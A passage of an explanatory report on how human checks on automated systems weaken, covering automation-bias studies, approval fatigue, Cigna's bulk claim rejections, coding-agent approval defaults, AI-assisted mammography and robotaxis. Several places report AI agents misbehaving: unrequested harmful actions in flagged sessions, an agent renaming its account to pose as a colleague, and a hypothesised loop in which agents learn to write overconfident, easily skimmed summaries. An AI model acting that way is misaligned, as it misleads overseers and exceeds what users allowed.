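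Accountability rules work less well for mistakes that mainly hurt outsiders. If a bank's model wrongly rejects good applicants, they go elsewhere and the bank may never notice. An accountability rule therefore also needs a way to find such mistakes, such as audits of rejected applications.

Data protection and discrimination law also contain accountability rules. The UK's data regulator warned companies that they remain responsible for personal data even when an AI system acts autonomously, as Hodge (2026) reported in *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*. Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 bars organisations from using automation as a defence against discrimination claims. It also voids contracts that shift liability for a vendor's or employer's own discriminatory acts onto the other. Without that provision, an employer could buy a cheap tool, remove its recruiters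 and use the contract to make the vendor liable for any discrimination.

None of these rules requires a person to review decisions. An organisation can obey them while software makes every decision, as long as someone with enough authority and money answers for the results. If it instead names a junior reviewer who has no control over the system, that person is only a "liability sponge" who takes the blame when the system fails.

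### How mandates weaken

Exemptions can remove a mandate from the decisions that most need it. Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 excludes activities related to fraud-prevention technology. MIDAS was a fraud-detection system, and suspected fraud was one of the reasons for Uber's automatic blocks, so similar systems might be exempt. The Act also covers only work that creates, or may create, an employer-employee relationship, which could exclude drivers who work as independent contractors.

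The Act would also do little to protect the insurer's claims clerk. The Act covers decisions on insurance claims, but it treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to an existing Colorado law on algorithms and discrimination. Other insurers must give customers notice and an explanation. Neither group appears to have to offer a human review of a claim.

Narrow definitions can have the same effect as exemptions. California's rules on automated decisions, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, apply only where a tool replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that an employer avoids the rules if its reviewer can interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This gives the employer a reason to keep a real reviewer, but also to pretend that it has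 one. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, asked Colorado to similarly exclude general-purpose AI tools from the Act when a human retains full authority over the decision.

Lawmakers can also delay a mandate until they replace it with a weaker one. Colorado passed its first AI Act in 2024 and never implemented it. Its replacement omits the duty of reasonable care and the required impact assessments and risk-management programmes, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). In October, the US Chamber of Commerce commented on the interim draft rules for the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, asking for at least another twelve months before businesses had to comply, or failing that a grace period or staged deadlines (Crenshaw, 2026).

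Companies need time to comply, especially when the state publishes its final rules only weeks before they take effect. But an employer that builds its hiring process without reviewers during a delay will have more reason to lobby for another delay than it had to lobby for the first.

Even a law in force may have little effect if nobody enforces it. Crenshaw quotes the Colorado attorney general's promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapt, and objects that the promise doesn't bind the office in the future. A court has also suspended enforcement while it considers a challenge by the AI company xAI. According to Staney, the suspension will last until two weeks after the judge rules.

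Colorado has also given its attorney general, who alone can enforce the Act's duties, few resources to do so. The legislature provided $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need an extra two-fifths of one employee. Until 2030, an organisation usually gets 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can take it to court, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. An employer that offered a careless review might therefore pay nothing the first time the state caught it.

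A rejected applicant can't sue under the Act, although existing rights to sue for discrimination remain. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cases the office has brought and how many organisations it has given time to correct their violations.

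## When is the checker still there but no longer checking?

A recruiter with the training, authority and time to overrule a hiring system can still stop examining its recommendations. The review is then a check in name only, even though it meets the conditions a law can set in advance. Usually nobody decides this should happen, and the recruiter may not notice it.

### How checking fades

Suppose the insurer's clerk reviews 400 claims a day, or one every 72 seconds. If the system gets 2% of claims wrong and the clerk catches 60% of the errors, the clerk corrects about five claims a day. If a better system gets only 0.1% wrong, the clerk finds an error about once every four days and otherwise confirms answers that are almost always correct. Checking less closely can then be sensible, but the clerk doesn't know the error rate. They see only the errors they find, so checking less also makes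 the system seem more accurate.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar account from interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI. One user said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

A manager who sees that the clerk rarely changes anything may double the quota to 800 claims a day, which leaves 36 seconds for each. This makes the checking worse, because people skip independent checks most when they have a lot to attend to. The psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey concluded this in 2010 from studies of aviation, medicine and the military, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026).

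Disagreeing with the system can also take more time and carry more risk for the clerk than agreeing. Approval takes one click, but suppose an override requires a written explanation that takes ten minutes. At the new quota, the clerk is expected to process almost 17 claims in that time. The clerk is also personally responsible for a wrong override, but can attribute a wrong approval to the system. After a few months, approval may be a habit that continues even if the manager restores the old quota.

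### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias can lead a clerk to refuse a valid claim because the system wrongly flagged it as fraudulent, or to pay a fraudulent one because the system did not flag it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission.

Wrong suggestions made radiologists much less accurate in an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. A real product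 that was wrong this often would probably not stay in use, so the experiment doesn't show how often such tools mislead radiologists in practice.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the whole gap came from the three cases with errors, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. The result may still apply to newer models, which make fewer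 mistakes than GPT-4o, because the trial measured how doctors responded to planted errors.

Those doctors used AI as an aid, whereas the people in Dissanayake and colleagues' main experiment had to check an AI's finished work. Each of the 36 participants completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic test in two, and passed the test but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The instructions warned that the test covered only basic functions.

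Participants fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They did more than run the required test in 65 of the 71 tasks, but much of this checking could not have revealed the defect. In one task, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't expose the fault, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In five other cases, participants produced evidence of a defect but didn't recognise what it meant.

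Attention also seemed to fade quickly in the experiment. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive, since the 11 cases came from only six people and some defects were much harder to find than others.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing their usual work found a much weaker effect or none. Some of the bias in experiments may therefore come from people having little reason to check. This doesn't easily explain the radiologists' results, because they were experts doing a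 familiar task, although no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

### Do training, explanations or incentives help?

All 44 doctors in the Pakistani trial had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The training was not enough to prevent their errors, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training reduced them.

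*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, concludes that an AI's explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations help when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A clerk can check an explanation that points to a line on a receipt by looking at the line, but a fluent paragraph on why a loss seems plausible mainly gives the clerk a reason to agree.

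A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues redesigned the record that a web-browsing agent gives its user to set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). The 12 participants found errors faster with the new display, but overall accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident with the new display that the agent was right. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

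The best evidence for incentives comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026). In one of its three experiments, 450 people answered reasoning questions and could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give wrong answers to some of the questions. About half of the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. When this group consulted the chatbot, they rejected its wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

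Even so, they accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The experiment also combined payment with feedback, so we can't tell which one helped. An insurer could pay a clerk for each error found, but it can't give immediate feedback on a claim unless it already knows the right answer.

Another experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per question. When the chatbot was wrong, its regular users answered 12.1% of questions correctly under the time limit and 20.4% without it. But Shaw and Nave found no reliable sign that the limit made people worse at telling good advice from bad. Some of the drop came from people running out of time, which counted as a wrong answer, whereas a clerk with a quota is more likely to approve a claim than to leave it unanswered.

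### Approval fatigue

Constant requests from an AI agent can make users inattentive, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. To judge a request properly, a user has to remember the agent's plan, know what it has already done and work out what the next step will change. The user is usually also trying to get work done with the agent.

Some users switch approval requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the agent acted with automatic approval, which some users chose because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 reports, the request didn't tell the user what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code. Such reports can't show how common the problem is, because people rarely report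 sessions that go well.

Anthropic and Perplexity both described approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in submissions to a US government consultation, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Asking for approval less often might help. In the user study in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people overseeing a web agent often accepted its actions passively, but almost always examined them when it explicitly asked for confirmation, for instance before placing an order. The study was too short to show whether they would keep doing so after months of such requests.

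Mitchell and colleagues make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". Theirs is a position paper with no new experiment. The studies it reviews give good evidence that people often accept wrong advice and struggle to stay alert while a machine does the work. But Mitchell and colleagues infer that overseeing agents causes a lasting loss of ability from studies of other kinds of automation and some early research on AI. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) consider the evidence on long-term skill loss early and contested.

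They also infer that poor oversight could make AI systems harder to oversee. Developers often train AI on human approval, and tired reviewers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim. Training on those approvals could produce more such summaries, which would encourage people to check even less. Each step is plausible, but nobody has measured the whole loop. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for it by tracking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewers show signs of fatigue.

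### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

The American health insurer Cigna employs doctors to decide whether treatments are medically necessary. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), published by the news organisation ProPublica, reported that some of these doctors rejected claims in bulk without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor said. The doctors used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis".

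Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to ProPublica's figures in InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. That is about 100 hours of doctors' time. Courthouse News reports that one doctor rejected as many as 60,000 claims in a month, which would take 20 hours at the same speed.

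Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so if the figures are right, the doctors weren't reviewing individual cases. But the figures don't show how many rejections were wrong. A simple rule could reject many claims correctly, and only an independent review of a sample of claims could establish its error rate.

Cigna called the report "misleading and inflammatory" and said the plaintiffs in the lawsuits that followed misunderstood how PxDx works and when the company uses it. In a court filing, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

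In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed some of the patients' claims against Cigna, including one for wrongful denial of benefits. The judge let the patients pursue the claim that Cigna broke its duty to members by leaving decisions on medical necessity to an algorithm, contrary to the terms of their plans (MLex, *Cigna must face trimmed US case over use of AI*, 2025). At that stage, a judge decides only whether a claim is plausible. In August 2026 the two sides were still gathering evidence and asked for more time (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). No court has yet decided in this case whether the doctors' reviews were adequate.

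### How to measure a checker

Suppose the insurer's system gets 200 of 10,000 claims wrong. The clerk overrides eight decisions, six of them correctly, and so catches 3% of the errors. If the system had made only ten errors, the clerk would have caught 60% of them with the same six corrections, and the override rate would still have been 0.08%.

Suppose the insurer estimates the system's error rate by having experienced staff decide 500 random claims without seeing the system's or the clerk's answers, and finds that the system got ten wrong. The true error rate is then probably between about 1% and 3.7%, which puts the clerk's catch rate between roughly 2% and 6%. This estimate is imprecise, but even a 6% catch rate would mean that the checkpoint is nominal.

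Planting errors is quicker, because the insurer already knows the right answers and can tell the clerk at once about any errors they missed. But the result can overstate how many errors the clerk catches if the machine's own errors are harder to spot. Ghanem proposes dividing the checker's miss rate on the machine's own errors by the miss rate on planted ones. A ratio above 1 means the person and the machine tend to fail on the same cases.

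For example, suppose half of the claims are simple and half are complicated. The system gets 1% of the simple claims and 3% of the complicated ones wrong. The clerk misses 20% of errors in simple claims and 80% in complicated ones. If the insurer plants errors equally in both kinds of claim, the clerk misses half of them. But three-quarters of the system's own errors are in complicated claims, so the clerk misses 65% of the system's errors overall, 1.3 times the rate for planted errors. Of the system's 200 errors, 130 get through, instead of the 100 that the insurer would estimate from the planted errors.

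The insurer can find out why the clerk misses errors by having the clerk decide some claims before seeing the system's answer. Suppose the system is wrong on 40 of these claims. If the clerk decides 28 of them correctly alone but then changes 20 of those answers to match the system, the clerk knows how to assess claims but defers too much. If the clerk gets only 5 right alone, the clerk needs better information or training. Deciding first also reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. But it takes longer because the clerk has to assess each claim in full, so the insurer might do it only for a sample.

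Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer for more complicated cases. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, though the longer time includes the repair. A clerk who knows that the insurer is timing reviews can easily fake a longer one by leaving a claim open while doing something else. Close monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the data for other purposes.

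### Why a nominal role is unstable, and who benefits from it

If a clerk catches 3% of errors, the insurer has a good reason to abolish the post. At the earlier figures of $0.40 per review and $50 per error, checking 10,000 claims costs $4,000 and prevents $300 of losses, so the insurer would save $3,700 by removing the clerk.

But a clerk who caught 60% of the errors would leave the insurer $2,000 better off than it would be with no clerk. If the insurer can restore proper checking for less than $2,000, it should repair the checkpoint rather than remove it. A manager who sees only eight overrides in 10,000 claims is unlikely to consider this, because the system looks almost perfect. Nobody has counted the 194 errors that the clerk missed, which cost $9,700.

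A firm may still keep a nominal checker because the person who signs off can take the blame. Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, whereas this person protects the technology and the company behind it by taking the blame.

The person who approves the work may not understand it. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment accepted code after running some tests, knowing what it was meant to produce but not understanding all of it. In a workplace, that participant's name would be on the approval. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that leaving the final approval to a person isn't enough to make them meaningfully responsible. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn that the usual records of an agent's actions create an "illusion of accountability".

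For an insurer with a million claims a year, the nominal clerk's post costs $370,000 more than it saves in errors. The insurer might still keep the post if the clerk's signature saved it more than that in fines and lawsuits. But that protection lasts only until someone looks at how the clerk made the decisions. The patients suing Cigna say its policies promised them a decision by a medical director, and they cite the 1.2-second reviews as evidence that they didn't get one.

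## Which checkpoints are going now, in software, medicine and driving?

A firm whose reviewers approve almost everything can repair the check, keep it for show or remove it. In August 2026 Anthropic removed one such check by default, after measuring how badly people performed it. Breast-screening programmes and robotaxi operators have also been removing people, based on different evidence and under different rules.

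### Software: approving each action

A coding agent is an AI program that edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Its work can pass through two human checkpoints. The developer may have to approve each command before it runs, and someone may have to review the finished change, called a pull request, before it joins the shared code.

Approval of single commands was already declining before anyone abolished it. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, originally asked permission for each action unless the user changed the settings. The Decoder, reporting on a study Anthropic published in February 2026, said that new users ran about 20% of sessions without any manual approval, while users with around 750 sessions ran over 40% that way. Growing trust may not explain the whole rise. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study's text by The Greek Courier, notes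 that manual approval was the default, so some users may have been changing a setting they had never wanted. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users, so some of them had apparently moved from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed (on the loop).

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic changed the default so that, in new sessions, an automated check examines each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. The change applied automatically to everyone on individual and team plans who hadn't already chosen a setting, while large corporate customers had to opt in at first.

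Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the evidence for the change. Users had been approving 97% of requests, which alone proves little because most commands are safe. But many users had already turned off the checkpoint before Anthropic removed it. 62% had at some point bypassed the requests or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off.

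The company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through a coding task, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Adding human approval back to the automated check would have stopped almost no additional commands. The check stopped 937 commands, including 800 that a person had approved. People stopped only six that the check allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total to 943.

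The testers worked in a test environment and had little to lose by approving. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in longer uninterrupted sessions, and reports that business users of the new mode produce about 25% more pull requests. Its evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those under the automated check. But users had chosen which mode to work in, and may have chosen different modes for different jobs. Still, the sixfold difference in the experiment is hard to attribute to these problems alone, which suggests that for routine commands the person was only a nominal checkpoint and the automated check was better.

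Users treat plans differently, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents for approval. Some of those rejections are surely changes of mind rather than caught errors, but a developer can judge a plan far more easily than the two-hundredth shell command of the afternoon. Anthropic still recommends that people review actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to production systems. At Adobe and the vehicle-software company Nuro, agents run under the automated check and then give engineers finished pull requests to review, so oversight relies more on this second checkpoint.

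### Software: reading the code

Nobody has a good figure for how much AI-written code is released without anyone reading it. The closest comes from *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026), which examined 33,596 pull requests that agents wrote for fairly popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It also compared agents' and people's pull requests within projects that had both. The table recombines the paper's counts.

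| | Agent-written, all projects | Agent-written, projects with both | Human-written, projects with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Only AI reviewed it | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| A person took part in the review | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

The last two columns compare changes within the same projects, where people took part in reviewing agent-written and human-written changes about equally often. So the low overall rate in the first column mostly reflects which projects use agents, and developers in those projects may have reviewed little before. This makes it much less likely that people have stopped checking agents' work than the first column alone suggests.

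However, taking part in a review can mean different things. About 26% of people's comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an AI, such as a request to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. Duma and colleagues also count a bare "thanks" as human review. A missing review doesn't show that nobody looked, because the developer who ran the agent may have read the code before submitting it. Some of these changes were also never merged into the shared code.

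An AI reviewer may not be an equal substitute for a human one. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), which covers 278,790 review conversations in 300 projects, found that developers adopted suggestions from human reviewers more often than those from AI reviewers. That could mean the AI's suggestions were worse, or that developers find it easier to ignore a machine than a colleague. A few projects have set their own limits on AI use. One quoted in *On Autopilot?* (2026) wants certain files "written by a human (with minimal help from a language model)".

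Large firms differ in how much human code review they keep. At Google, AI generates three-quarters of new code and human developers review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Human review seems to be declining at Anthropic and OpenAI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". It also cites Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who says Anthropic is at a stage where automatic reviews guard the code and people step in only for exceptions. These are remarks by individuals, and neither company has published the share of its code that people read. Amazon, by contrast, was adding human review after a series of outages. The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that senior engineers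 there would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior colleagues.

Google DeepMind's figures are less reassuring than they look. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and concluded that humans remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But according to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), the company counts a change as fully autonomous if a person gave fewer than three rounds of instruction. By that definition, 11.9% of changes were fully autonomous, and the 88.1% is the remainder.

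That measures how much help the agent needed, and doesn't directly measure checking. The 88% would include a change that a developer corrected five times and then accepted unread, while a change made from one instruction would count as autonomous even if the developer read every line. The figure may also soon be out of date. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in late November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

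If people can't read all the code, a lab could instead test whether they understand a sample of it. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick a finished piece of research and question the people responsible, who must explain it without an AI's help. If they can't, the lab would pause any release that depends on it. If a quarter of a lab's work would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Relatively few audits would therefore detect a general loss of understanding, but they could easily miss a single experiment that nobody understood.

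### Medicine: the second reader

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram separately, a practice called double reading. If either sees something suspicious, they or their colleagues discuss the case and decide whether to call the woman back. Each reader is a check on the other, which is useful because cancers are rare and easy to miss. It is also expensive, because the programme pays for about 2,000 readings to find a handful of cancers in 1,000 women.

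A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women tested whether AI could replace most second readings of mammograms. For half of the women, two radiologists read each mammogram as usual. For the other half, AI software scored each mammogram for risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or below and two read those that scored 10, with the AI's marks available to them. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, and the trial removed only second readings.

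Gommers and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026 (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*). They found that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for double reading, with no more false alarms. Interim results had already shown a 44% cut in reading workload, according to a January 2026 report by the medical news site ecancer. If double reading takes 2,000 readings per 1,000 women, the cut leaves about 1,120, so roughly one woman in eight had a second reader.

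Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, so finding more isn't always better. A stricter test is the number of interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings. These include cancers the readers missed and fast-growing ones that appeared later. They were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a plausible range from about 35% fewer to 18% more.

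Whether that is good enough depends on who has to prove what, as it did with cockpit crews. The trial's designers had decided beforehand to accept AI if it led to less than 20% more interval cancers, and the result narrowly met that standard. A programme that required proof of fewer interval cancers would not have it yet. The trial's standard seems reasonable here because the other measures all favoured AI.

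However, the trial added AI and removed most second readings at the same time. It therefore shows that the new arrangement did at least as well as the old one, but not that a second reader adds nothing once a programme has AI. Two readers with AI might have found still more cancers, at twice the labour. The trial also used only one AI product and fairly experienced radiologists, who had trained under double reading. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists deferred to wrong suggestions much more than experienced ones did, and a programme that keeps single reading for twenty years will eventually rely on radiologists who trained with the AI.

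Some programmes didn't wait for the final results. In November 2021, the Capital Region of Denmark, which includes Copenhagen, began using AI to select low-risk mammograms that only one reader would check. Lauritzen and colleagues (2024) reported in *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening for Breast Cancer* that reading workload fell by about a third and the share of women in whom screening found cancer rose from 0.70% to 0.82%. They compared the periods before and after the change, so something else could have contributed. In Stockholm, the Capio Sankt Göran hospital replaced one of its two readers with AI in 2023, after a different Swedish study.

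Britain has been slower. In February 2025 its government announced a trial called EDITH, with nearly 700,000 women, to test whether AI would let the English programme have one specialist read each scan instead of two. Germany's rules require double reading, so its programme kept both radiologists while researchers tested AI on more than 460,000 women.

In each place, the decision belonged to a hospital or health authority that pays for the readings and is also accountable for missed cancers. Radiologists had little reason to oppose dropping the second reading. Many countries have too few radiologists, so a programme that drops it gives its readers other work, whereas no such shortage protected flight engineers' jobs.

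### Driving: from the front seat to a remote desk

A safety driver sits behind the wheel of a self-driving car, watches the road and takes over if the car makes a mistake. This is about the hardest form of on-the-loop oversight, since the driver may have nothing to do for hours and then a second to react.

California removed the driver's role in stages. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and public use, and a company that wants to charge passengers needs a further permit from the state's Public Utilities Commission. Arizona required much less. The robotaxi company Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, opened its driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. In August 2023, Waymo and its rival Cruise received permission on the same day to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour.

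Cruise lost its permission to run driverless cars within three months. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it concluded that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise put drivers back in some cars in 2024, but its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxis that December.

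Tesla moved faster in Texas, which required no state permit for driverless cars when the company launched its robotaxis in Austin in June 2025. At first, an employee sat in the passenger seat and could stop the car. In January 2026, Tesla began offering some rides with no employee in the car. It kept people at the wheel in California, where it lacked the permits for such rides.

Driverless cars still have people working as remote assistants. A Waymo car that can't tell whether a lane is closed, for example, sends pictures and a question to a remote worker. The worker answers or suggests a route, and the car does the driving. Cruise said in 2023 that it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. The Chinese operator Pony.ai reported one for every 20 in 2025 and was aiming for one for every 30. In February 2026 Waymo told Senator Edward Markey that about 70 were on duty at any time for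 about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because not every car in a fleet is on the road and companies count other support staff separately.

A safety driver could correct a mistake that the car's software hadn't detected, but a remote assistant mostly sees the situations that the software flags. Sending only an insurer's uncertain claims to a clerk has the same weakness, because nobody reviews the errors that the system is confident about. The software in the Cruise car that dragged the pedestrian had misclassified the collision, and the car moved without waiting for a remote assistant's input.

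People also get the answers wrong. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin sent a remote worker a query about whether a school bus had its warning signals on. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus, according to a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board.

The ratio of cars to workers matters most when many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark all over the city. Waymo's cars could treat these junctions as four-way stops, but they sometimes sent a request for confirmation first. So many cars did this at the same time that the requests backed up and cars blocked junctions. One worker for 43 cars is plenty if each car needs help for a minute every few hours, but if half of the cars send requests in the same five minutes, each worker has about 21 cars waiting.

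The best evidence that driverless cars are safe came after companies had removed the safety drivers. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for Waymo, compared its cars' crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had about 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. This strongly supports replacing ordinary drivers with Waymo's cars, but it doesn't show what a safety driver would have added, which would require comparing the same cars with and without one.

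Testing beforehand could hardly have settled the question. An architect of driver-assistance systems interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* aims for one failure per 100 million hours. A fleet of 3,000 cars driving 15 hours a day would need about six years to drive that many hours once.

California law now protects what remains of the human role in driverless cars. Assembly Bill 1777, which took effect in July 2026, requires that emergency workers be able to reach a remote human operator through the car or by telephone. Companies there can keep raising the number of cars per operator, but they can't eliminate operators entirely.

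### What explains the difference in speed?

| | Approving an agent's actions | Reviewing code | Second mammogram reader | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What has gone | Approval of routine actions, by default | Some human reading, with no reliable total | Most second readings, in programmes that have changed | The person in the car, in some cities |
| Main evidence | The vendor's experiment and usage data | Little that anyone has published | A randomised trial, though some programmes moved earlier | Test miles first, crash comparisons afterwards |
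| When errors show | At once or much later | Often much later | Up to about two years later | Usually at once |
| Can anyone undo the harm? | Often | Often, if someone notices in time | Rarely | Rarely |
| Who bears it | Mostly the user and the user's employer | The firm and its customers | The patient | Passengers and other road users |
| Who must agree | The vendor or the user | The firm or project | A hospital or health authority | State regulators, to very different degrees |

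The need for outside approval best fits how quickly human checkpoints are removed. Anthropic made approval of each action optional by default in Claude Code about 18 months after launching it in February 2025, and could move that fast because it needed nobody's permission. The same contrast appears within driving, where Tesla removed the employee from some cars in Texas but not in California, and within medicine, between Copenhagen and Germany. Who bears the harm also fits the speed of removal, probably because governments demand approval mainly where outsiders could get hurt.

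Time alone is a misleading measure, however. Waymo took 11 years to open a public service without drivers, but for most of that time its cars weren't good enough, much as Strowger's switch wasn't good enough to replace AT&T's operators.

Reversibility helps to explain which actions still need a person. Anthropic's automated check concentrates on irreversible actions, and a developer can usually restore an earlier version of the code. But agents' mistakes are often harder to undo. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, restoring the agent to its state before the error would have been enough in only 35. In one run, an agent that couldn't find a colleague in a company chat renamed its own account to the colleague's name and waited 81 turns for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would have left the account with the wrong name.

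Driving is an exception to the pattern that human checks should stay where errors can cause severe and irreversible harm. A robotaxi can kill someone, yet companies removed safety drivers in several cities while most of Europe still had each mammogram read twice. The most likely reason is the size of the saving. If a safety driver and a remote assistant each cost $30 an hour, replacing safety drivers with one remote assistant per 43 cars cuts the cost from $30 to about $0.70 for each hour a car is in service. A robotaxi that keeps its safety driver costs more to run than an ordinary taxi. A second mammogram reading takes a radiologist a few minutes at most, so a screening programme can afford to keep it. The cost of review in the break-even rule was therefore far higher for driving.

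Error visibility alone doesn't predict how quickly human checks are removed either. Robotaxi crashes are public and immediate, which let California's regulator allow the cars in stages and suspend Cruise within weeks. Missed cancers take up to two years to appear, so many screening authorities have waited for long trials. Visible errors seem to speed up removal in these two fields, but software has dropped its checks fastest even though an agent's errors can be as slow to surface, relative to the length of the job, as errors in screening. In the failed agent runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the error typically entered about a fifth of the way through, and the symptom appeared about two-thirds of a run later.

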